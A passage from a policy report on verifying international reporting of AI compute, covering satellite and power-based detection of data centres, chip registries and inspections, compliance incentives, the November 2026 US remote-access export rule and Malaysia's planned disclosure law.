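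The evidence for the exact figure is thin. It comes from a single open-source image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. But there were only four smaller sites, all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could as easily be 5 megawatts as 10. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the published ones.

Even so, the detection limit is far above the illustrative facility threshold of 758 H100s. Sites with between 758 and 10,000 H100s would have to report, but a foreign government would probably not notice if they didn't. These sites can matter because a cluster at the detection limit reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, as the earlier table of clusters showed, and one a quarter of that size takes about four months.

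A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is harder to hide, because finishing it in four months takes about 24,000 H100s and 24 megawatts. This is another argument for the higher threshold in an agreement between rivals, because they could hope to spot an undeclared site large enough for 10²⁶ FLOP but not one only large enough for 10²⁵. The argument weakens if developers learn to train efficiently across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that centres with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. Five of them would have enough chips to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a little under four months, and each would be below the detection limit.

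Electricity records can confirm a suspicion, but they rarely identify a site alone. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Electricity data and images work better together, since a building that looks ordinary but uses 15 megawatts warrants further investigation.

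All these checks become less reliable when an owner hides a site, for example by disguising the building or generating its own power. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that nobody could then rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that a determined and well-funded state is doing the hiding, think searching for buildings might work above about 50,000 chips. They prefer tracking the chips, because few factories make them and a chip is hard to find once it has disappeared.

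Images also help to check declared sites. Epoch AI estimates a building's power from the number and size of its cooling units, then estimates its chips from the power. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, its model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document. The result can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. On that basis, a government could not use images to tell 100,000 chips from 85,000, but if they suggested 100,000, it would have good reason to question a declaration of 40,000.

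### Chips made in China

Chip accounting works best when the seller keeps records that the buyer cannot control. For Nvidia's chips, such records would come from Nvidia, TSMC and the three firms that supply high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Huawei designs its Ascend chips and, as far as Epoch AI can tell, sells almost all of them within China. Foreign governments have no invoices to compare with a Chinese declaration, so they would depend on records from Chinese factories.

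For now, foreigners can use the supply of memory to set a rough ceiling on China's chip output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. So China can't now be making millions of top-class chips in secret. The ceiling will become less useful as Chinese memory makers expand, because foreigners can't see their records either.

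Satellite images can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to follow Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. It uses signs such as spinning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside to judge whether a building has started operating. The site's estimated capacity rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. The images do not show what is inside, so Epoch AI assumes particular Ascend models and relies on a report that about 76% of the area's racks are occupied. If the true share were 50%, the site would hold about 53,000 H100-equivalents.

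Chinese chips are in one respect easier to detect from above because they need more electricity for the same work. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site holds about 12,000 H100-equivalents, compared with fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's ratio. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is reportedly planning a site of about a gigawatt with Huawei chips at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia (The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources). A site that large would be hard to miss, but Ascend clusters of a few thousand chips in ordinary buildings are harder to detect.

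Chinese officials would have a similar complaint about American chips. Google's own processors, which it has so far mostly kept for itself, amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI is least confident about its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. Other companies help to make these chips, but none is likely to show its records to the Chinese government. Requiring only Huawei to disclose its factory records would look one-sided. The parties could instead require every maker of AI chips to report its output and let a joint team visit the factories. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so few visits would be needed. Three of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include such inspections.

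### Checking a declared site

The simplest check on a site is to visit it. Inspectors can draw serial numbers at random from the owner's inventory and ask to see those chips. If 5% of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, whether the site held 2,000 chips or 200,000. This catches owners who list chips that aren't there. To find chips that the owner left out of the inventory, inspectors also have to choose racks on the floor and look up the serial numbers of the chips in them. They need to be able to choose any rack, subject to the rules on managed access.

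Scher and Thiergart consider site visits technically possible today but politically difficult. If chips could be moved out between visits, the two would add cameras and gate controls, which have precedents in nuclear treaties. Continuous cameras seem excessive for a regime that only collects quarterly figures. Unannounced visits to a few sites each year would give owners a reason to keep their inventories correct.

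Location checks, which time a chip's replies to servers in known places, could reduce the number of visits. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would require a round trip of at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays could cause it.

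Nvidia's H100 already contains a private key that it could use to sign its replies. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key would be safe from a capable state with physical access to the chip. They estimated in November 2024 that chips with better security were at least two years away. A separate secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside each existing chip might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Each side would also need to be confident that the other had not built a hidden weakness into the device.

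### Checking declared work

Counting chips does not show how they were used. An authority could investigate this with what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, in which the operator explains how it used its chips' time and a verifier checks that the unexplained time is too little for an undeclared run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. The verifier confirms 15 million hours of declared training, 4 million hours of inference and 1.4 million idle hours. The remaining 1.2 million hours are enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 7 million hours, so the site cannot have done one, even though the verifier does not know how the remaining hours were used.

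Confirming the declared hours is the difficult part. Power meters can show whether chips were busy or idle, and the pattern of power use gives some indication of the type of work. Scher and Thiergart expect identifying work this way to be unreliable against a state that wants to disguise it, though temporary access to the operator's code would help. An operator might also claim that a declared job needed more hours than it did. Baker and colleagues therefore list as an open research problem how to estimate the best performance a given job could have achieved on a given cluster.

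Network taps record the data that chips exchange, which reveals much more than power use does. They could show whether a cluster ran only the declared job. But this traffic contains parts of the model, so both sides would have to examine the devices and agree on what information may leave them. Baker and colleagues think some versions could be added to existing hardware, while the strongest would need redesigned equipment around the chip.

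A verifier can also repeat part of the training. The developer saves snapshots during training, and the verifier picks some intervals between snapshots at random, runs them again and compares the results. If a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer falsified 10% of them, repeating 30 gives a 96% chance of including at least one false interval. If the developer falsified only 1%, the chance falls to 26%. For the French run of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, repeating 30 intervals would take 1,000 H100s about five days.

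Re-running samples requires the developer's code, data and intermediate models, which the reporting form excludes by design. It would have to be done on a cluster that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Verifiers also need tests that can recognise code and data designed to deceive them. Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work took place, so verifiers must also use compute accounting to show that there was no other work.

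Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder alternative for chips that an operator says it uses only for inference. The operator could connect the chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see any code. This would make declarations of inference more credible but the hardware less flexible.

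Baker and colleagues group the options into six layers: security features on the chip, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They expect that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so the system would still work if one failed. The table lists the layers alongside the simpler checks on hardware. Scher and Thiergart made the time estimates in November 2024.

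| Method | What it checks | State of development | Time estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Completeness of hardware reports | No new technology needed | Under a year |
| Site visits | Number and location of chips | Possible now, given access | None needed |
| Location check by the chip itself | Rough location | Needs better chip security | At least two years |
| Location device added to existing chips | Rough location | Needs development | One to two years, plus a year to produce and install |
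| Security features on the chip | What the chip ran | Needs research, and perhaps new chips | Years; over a year just to replace most existing chips |
| Network taps and similar attached devices | Whether the work matched the declaration | Needs research | Under two years for one design |
| Power sensors with re-running | Whether the declared work explains the chips' time | Needs research and trusted clusters | Years |
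| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any false or missing report | Ready | None needed |
| National intelligence | Any false or missing report | In use | None needed |

Those estimates were made two years ago, but a two-year estimate counts from when somebody funds the work. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack. Governments should not plan a first agreement assuming that any of the technical methods for checking work will be ready.

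### People who know

A hidden data centre needs builders, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready for use. They propose narrow, non-public channels, so that an employee can report an undeclared cluster without publishing the company's secrets. How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A site with 2,000 chips might have only a few dozen carefully chosen witnesses, far fewer than a site with 100,000.

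A whistleblower programme may be the best-value check against a company that deceives its own government. An engineer at an American or French cloud firm could report a missing site to the national authority and receive legal protection at home. If the government was hiding the site, the engineer would have to contact a foreign or international body, perhaps at the risk of prison. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, but no clause in a reporting agreement would make an employee in that position feel safe. Interviews would also be less reliable when the government is hiding a site, because it could prepare its staff beforehand.

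### How the IAEA learned to look for undeclared sites

In its first decades of inspection, the IAEA mostly checked states' declarations. Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, inspectors confirmed that the nuclear material a state had declared was still where it should be. Iraq had such an agreement, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had run a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. Their checks of the declared material had not uncovered the work in other buildings.

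The agency's board responded in May 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, every building on a nuclear site, and trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit these places to resolve a question, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take swabs to look for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force.

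Most of the extra declarations cover things a secret programme would need, so hiding one facility would require false entries in several lists. A compute regime could likewise require declarations of large grid connections, private power plants and orders for the networking equipment that links thousands of chips. It would have no equivalent of the swabs, which work because enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later. A room that once held 5,000 AI chips looks much like any other empty server room.

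The precedent is less encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, which both accepted weaker versions of the protocol as recognised nuclear-weapon states. The American protocol, in force since 2009, lets the government exclude activities on national security grounds. China's, in force since 2002, mainly covers its nuclear cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. Neither country has agreed to the kind of search that non-nuclear states accept. Moving from the standard agreement to the protocol also took 25 years and a serious failure, so a compute regime should at least commit the parties in its first text to reviewing whether they need the right to visit undeclared sites.

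### How much checking is enough

How much checking the regime needs depends on what a country could gain by lying. If China left a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents out of its report, the omission would be 0.5% of its estimated total of two million, too little to change any conclusion another government might draw about Chinese capacity. But if an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, China could use that site to break the ban every month.

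An agreement that sets limits therefore has to find almost all AI chips. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which usually uses 24,000 H100s, that means leaving a cheat with fewer than 240. One of the proposed treaties in *How to Catch a GPU* starts monitoring at 16 H100s. Satellites can't find clusters this small, so such treaties rely on tracking every chip and supervising it permanently.

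A reporting regime could have the more modest goal of detecting whether a major party left out a tenth of its compute. For China that would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 20 sites at the satellite detection limit. Makers' delivery records, satellite comparisons for sites above 10 megawatts, a few random visits a year and a protected channel for employees would have a reasonable chance of exposing an omission of that size. None of this needs new technology. Without foreign access to Chinese factory records, the chances would be lower but still better than today, when outsiders must estimate the whole Chinese total.

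These checks would support the hardware figures much better than the reports on training runs. A developer could declare all its chips honestly and still describe a large training run as inference. If it rented the chips, the provider's records would show the chip-hours but probably not the purpose. If it owned them, a foreign government would have nothing to compare with the declaration. National authorities could inspect training logs at home and tell their partners how many they had checked, but this would do little to reassure a partner that distrusted them. In a first agreement between rivals, governments would have to take the reports on runs mostly on trust, and should give them less weight than the chip counts.

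If the parties think they may want limits later, they should start early on the registry of serial numbers and on research into taps, sensors and trusted clusters. Every year without the registry adds millions of chips that somebody would have to find afterwards. The research should include attempts by each side to defeat the other's designs. Baker and colleagues warn that these devices could leak secrets or concentrate power in whoever controls them, and suggest that any device able to switch chips off should need approval from several parties.

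## Giving governments and companies reasons to comply

Verification gives a party some chance of being caught, but whether that is enough to keep it honest depends on what it would lose and what it has to hide. A simple condition describes the choice. A party reports honestly when

benefit of membership + chance of detection × penalty > filing cost + value of the secret

The penalty is the total harm to a party if others catch it breaking the rules, including fines, lost licences and lost trust. The value of the secret is what the party loses when others learn the figure.

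### The condition in numbers

The table applies the condition to a cloud company with one large cluster to declare and to a state deciding whether to report its national total. All figures are illustrative. The state's figures are in points because governments cannot assign a monetary value to military secrets.

| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of membership | $5 million | 50 |
| Penalty if caught | $60 million | 70 |
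| Chance of detection | 20% | 20% |
| Expected penalty | $12 million | 14 |
| Filing cost | $2 million | 5 |
| Value of the secret | $10 million | 35 |
| Benefit plus expected penalty | $17 million | 64 |
| Filing cost plus secret | $12 million | 40 |

Under this condition, both should report honestly. But the condition overstates the incentive to comply, because it assumes that a party that conceals something loses the benefit of membership. In practice, a member that files a false report keeps the benefit until someone catches it. Correcting for this means multiplying both the benefit and the penalty by the chance of detection. The company's expected loss is then 20% of $65 million, or $13 million, still slightly more than the $12 million that honesty costs it. If the chance of detection fell to 15%, the company would do better to conceal the cluster.

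If the state hides some of its hardware, it has a 20% chance of losing 120 points, an expected loss of 24. Reporting honestly costs it 40. It would still gain from joining honestly, because the benefit is 50, but it gains more by joining and hiding some hardware. Its partners would have to raise the chance of detection above one in three, or the penalty above 150 points, to make honest reporting its best choice.

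A state can refuse to join the regime and owe no penalty, whereas a company can escape a legal duty only by moving its business. Penalties are therefore most useful against companies, and states need a benefit from membership that they would miss.

### What moves companies

Under mutual recognition, each authority accepts a report filed with another as meeting its own requirement. A developer that sells its models in the EU, the United States, Japan, Britain and Canada could report a training run once instead of five times, using one method of counting. That would appeal to multinational developers and cloud companies, but it would not help a Chinese developer that trains and sells only at home. For now it would save even the multinationals little work, because the EU is the only one of those five that requires a compute figure. The saving would grow as more countries pass reporting laws,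 and it is easier to agree on one form before each country has written its own. The EU would probably have to amend the AI Act before an American filing could replace a notification to the Commission.

Fines work on companies with sales or property in a government's jurisdiction. EU fines can reach 3% of turnover. For breaches of American export controls and sanctions, Mondaq puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 758 H100s would cost about $23 million, so the maximum penalty for selling them illegally would be about $45 million. In the worst cases, individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties don't deter a company that hides a cluster on its own government's orders, because that same government would have to enforce them.

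Losing access to suppliers can hurt a company more than a fine. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to companies on the Entity List, a blacklist kept by the US export-control agency, BIS. In November 2026, BIS added seven companies in South-East Asia, including the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed International and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's investment authority then prepared to advise every data centre in the country not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. Megaspeed has said it takes its export-control obligations "extremely seriously".

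A joint regime could use a milder penalty than blacklisting. If providers may not release chips for a large run without a run identifier, an authority could refuse new identifiers to a developer whose reports are overdue. Most developers would feel the effect sooner than they would with a fine. Blacklisting has less effect on a company such as Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019 and has built its AI business around its own chips.

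### What moves states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes using market access to encourage states to comply. An international organisation would certify states, while national regulators would continue to deal with companies. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling AI chips to those states. The proposal is partly modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards that national aviation authorities enforce.

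Sanctions often fail because each country would prefer that others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose to solve this by making enforcement a condition of certification. If Indonesia lost its certificate and Japan kept trading with it, Japan would risk its own certificate and its trade with all the other members. Governments would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, which reverses the usual problem. States that lack the staff to monitor companies could ask the organisation to do it for them.

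A ban on imports with AI anywhere in their supply chain would strongly affect smaller states that export to members or want to host data centres, but would have little effect on the United States or China. Japan and the EU could not credibly threaten to ban all such Chinese products because China had omitted a chip count from its report. As AI spreads through manufacturing, the ban would cover more trade and the threat would become less credible. A reporting regime would need a smaller penalty. For example, member governments could buy cloud services only from companies whose home country files its reports.

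Access to chips is a narrower incentive. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a club of states that would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other members and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology in return for safeguards.

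The US already attaches such conditions to chip exports. According to Mondaq, its 2025 deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia included strict security and reporting requirements for selected users. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen its customers so that unauthorised users can't reach the chips remotely. It also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the volume shipped to American customers.

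Chip access is a strong incentive for Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and other states that depend on American designs. It has some influence on China, where companies still want Nvidia's chips, but that influence weakens each year as domestic production grows. It gives the United States no reason to comply, because the United States controls the supply. American officials are also unlikely to offer China their best chips in return for quarterly statistics, since they restrict those chips to slow China down.

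That leaves information as the main thing the two largest parties can offer each other. A secretariat can easily withhold the quarterly totals from any government that has not filed its own. Britain, Canada and Japan would benefit clearly, since they would learn about most of the world's compute by declaring a small part of it. The United States would benefit less because it has the most to reveal, and its government would have to value a reliable Chinese figure more than it feared giving its own. Companies gain almost nothing from such an exchange, so their governments would still have to compel them to file.

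### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has already given data centres around the world a strong reason to collect compute data. On 16 November 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect three days later, before the public had commented.

The rule responds to a chip rental business that developed under earlier export controls. Since October 2023, sellers had needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a third country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 text did not specify whether the licence requirement covered renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips rented time on them in South-East Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand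 became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. This figure, which equals 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, is the source of the facility threshold used in earlier sections. The same rule applies to companies headquartered in Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. The limit seems to apply to all such customers combined, so a data centre that rents 400 H100s to each of two Chinese companies would exceed it.

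Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes several provisions that close obvious ways around the limit:

- Data centres that operate as a single pool count as one, even if only a network connects them.
- Renting through an intermediary counts too. A licence may be necessary if a Singaporean customer uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.
- The control stays with the chips after their sale. If a data centre later starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit, its operator needs a licence.

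The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it.

The customer checks cover more customers than the limit itself. A supplier must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and be able to show BIS the results. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. Even a data centre with only Japanese customers therefore has to check them to prove that they are not Chinese.

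The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whoever will use them. BIS considers chips sent to these five countries more likely to be diverted to China. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date.

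Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to American chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

Parts of the rule may also be unlawful. BIS used to advise that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because it is a service and the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that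 BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. If a court agreed, it could strike down the customer checks along with the licences.

The next day, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and departing from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", but also called for consultation. Beijing had some means of retaliating, since its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

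### How the rule helps reporting and harms it

The rule makes companies gather much of what a joint regime would require. The monthly reports cover three of the seven fields on the illustrative form: the owner, the place, and the type and number of chips. Another provision requires something close to a provider's report on its customer. Data centres may exceed the limit without a licence if the Chinese customer uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products in an online shop. BIS must then receive the customer's name, the TPP provided and an account of the checks.

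A provider that has already collected this information can copy it into a joint regime's form with little extra work. The records would still have large gaps, because they omit the FLOP and dates of training runs and cover only chips under American control. They may also become less reliable. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had told cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. BIS considers the 2023 control to apply at 50% of a data centre's compute. If declared Chinese rentals now cluster just under 758 H100s per data centre, officials should suspect that operators are arranging their contracts or paperwork to avoid triggering the rule.

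The harm is that China now has a recent example of customer data being used for export controls. Besides setting a new limit, BIS stated that the 2023 control had always covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

Suppose a joint regime had existed in 2025, and a Malaysian operator had reported that one Chinese developer used 60% of its 5,000 H100s. The operator could reasonably have believed this was legal, but eighteen months later its report would have been evidence against it. Under the new rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use a similar report to identify which data centres to ask about their licences.

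In the state example, suppose there is an even chance that honest figures would lead to new controls, and that these would mean a loss of 60 points for the state. This adds 30 points to the value of the secret and raises the total loss from honest reporting from 40 to 70. That is more than the 64 points in favor of honest reporting. It is also more than the benefit of 50, so the state would do better to stay out than to join and report honestly. It would still gain by joining and hiding some of its hardware, so a false report is the more likely result.

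Reporting its compute might make things worse for China. American officials could read a low total as proof that export controls work and a high one as proof that they need tightening, so Beijing may see no figure as safe to declare. Silence may offer little protection either, since the United States wrote the November rule without any Chinese reports and could write another.

### A promise not to use the reports

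The obvious remedy is to forbid parties from using the information they receive to design, justify or enforce export controls or sanctions. The tax exchange has such a limit, and misuse of tax reports is fairly easy to expose because a company can challenge its tax bill and ask how officials calculated it. Misuse of compute reports would be harder to expose, because governments seldom have to show their evidence when they tighten export controls.

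Beijing would also have to believe that the promise would last. American policy has changed direction several times recently. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule, opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026, and restricted rented compute in November. In between, it issued guidance on the 2023 control, which *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (Wise, 2026) describes as closing an ambiguity left by the May 2025 decision. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but it said in its announcement that the November rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A promise from the Commerce Department might therefore not bind the officials who would decide whether to break it.

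An act of Congress would be more convincing than a promise by officials, and the United States probably needs one anyway before it can share company data. The parties could also agree that if one of them imposed a new compute control on another, the other could suspend its reports for two quarters without having to prove a motive. A party considering a control would then know in advance what it would lose. But China could use any American control as a reason to stop reporting, and there would probably be one most years.

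China is unlikely to believe a promise alone at present, so the regime would have to reassure it mainly by leaving information out of the reports. If China reported its total compute in H100-equivalents without naming the chips' makers, the figure would not show how many restricted Nvidia chips the country holds. The omission would also prevent foreign governments from comparing the total with Nvidia's or Huawei's deliveries, which is one of the better ways to check it. That may be acceptable for a first agreement, because China would probably not report a total otherwise.

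The promise would be easier to keep among allies. Canada or Japan could test it in court or raise it with a friendly government, and neither is the target of the American controls.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is caught between these two effects. It hosts data centres for both American and Chinese customers, and AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the sector since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

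On 12 November 2026, four days before the American rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. According to The Vanguard USA, the national news agency Bernama reported that Malaysia would write the requirement into law. Reuters (2026), in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, described a law under consideration, which is closer to the legal position. The government expects to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027 but has yet to approve it, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). No rule in force at the end of 2026 requires these disclosures across the sector.

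The minister said he was concerned about re-export, and that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later sent them abroad. Electricity figures could help to reveal this kind of re-export, though they can't replace a count of the chips. If 5,000 declared H100s draw almost no power, they may no longer be in the data centre. The minister did not say whether owners would have to list models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

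The plan has two gaps that matter for a joint regime. First, it covers only chips under American export controls, as Johari later confirmed. A site in Johor with 5,000 Huawei chips could train a large model but would have nothing to declare. Second, the ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers and was only starting to collect them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said in the same article, which The Straits Times republished from the Malaysian newspaper The Star, that operators had never had to disclose such information and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. He recommended giving operators a confidential channel for reporting to the authorities.

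The terms of the American rule explain Malaysia's motive. When BIS decides on a licence for one of the five countries, it considers how effective that country's export controls are and how well its authorities cooperate, so a register of imported chips strengthens Malaysia's case for importing more. Johari offered to confirm details to the American authorities if they asked. He also told operators to comply with the rule while his ministry was still asking Washington to clarify it.

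Access to chips can get a host state to act within weeks, but the register it pushed Malaysia towards was built for American enforcement, and Chinese companies will see it that way. In May 2025, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped to enforce American guidance against the use of Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking Chinese law, according to Asia News Network's *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (2025). That warning concerned a different measure, but a similar warning about customer checks would leave a Chinese-owned operator in Johor unable to satisfy both governments.

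The illustrative link agreement with the secretariat would give Malaysia a more neutral version of the same law, because it would cover large sites regardless of who made their chips and China would have a seat in the secretariat. Operators would have little extra work, and Malaysia could benefit considerably in its diplomacy by describing the register as an international commitment instead of a service to one side. BIS might value the register less if Malaysia also promised not to pass on customers' names, so Malaysia would have to weigh that promise against its licences.

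### Two records of participation

Many governments don't file reports when doing so brings neither a benefit nor a penalty, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. The treaty has no inspectors. Instead, since 1987 its members have promised to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In the late 2010s, only about 80 of some 180 members filed in a typical year, and the share did not pass half until the 2020s.

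A state loses nothing by not filing, and it can still read the reports that others share with the members. For a small country with few laboratories, filing takes little effort but brings almost no benefit. States may also file false reports. The Soviet Union took part in the early rounds of reporting without declaring the largest secret biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president acknowledged only in 1992.

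The low filing rate overstates the problem in one way, because the United States, Russia and China have generally filed, and many of the missing reports would have had little in them. A compute regime, by contrast, could have a high filing rate and still be ruined by one absence. If five of its six authorities filed, participation would be 83%, but if the missing one were the American authority, the reports would cover at most 28% of the world's compute. The parties should therefore measure participation by the share of compute that the reports cover.

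The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a far better record. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987. It now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, and nearly all of them file the yearly data it requires.

Trade restrictions contributed to this. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the protocol, and later had to ban exports to those countries too. A country that stayed out risked losing both its suppliers and its customers. But a non-party could avoid the restrictions if it kept to the protocol's limits and submitted data to prove it.

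The effect of the restrictions is hard to separate from that of money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. The fund also supports the national offices that collect the data, which directly lowers the cost of filing. Substitutes for the chemicals were also becoming available, so joining became cheaper over time.

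A compute regime could copy most of this for host states. Members could make it easier for any country that files reports to buy chips, whether or not it joins, and pay for a small office in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta to compile the reports. Such a condition is practical because AI chips have few suppliers, as it was for ozone-depleting chemicals because they had few producers.

The precedent does not yet fit China. Restrictions encourage reporting only if reporting lifts them, and China can't get the American restrictions lifted that way. Washington could try linking the two on a small scale with the H200 licences, by raising the 50% limit in any year after China had filed all four quarterly totals.

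## Reaching agreement: forum, sequence and first version

Tying chip licences to Chinese reports would require a deal between Washington and Beijing. The two countries' presidents have discussed AI at three summits in 2026 and will probably meet again in December. As of early December, no known public text commits either government to report compute.

### What the United States and China have agreed

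After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that he described the plan as a "protocol" meant particularly to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

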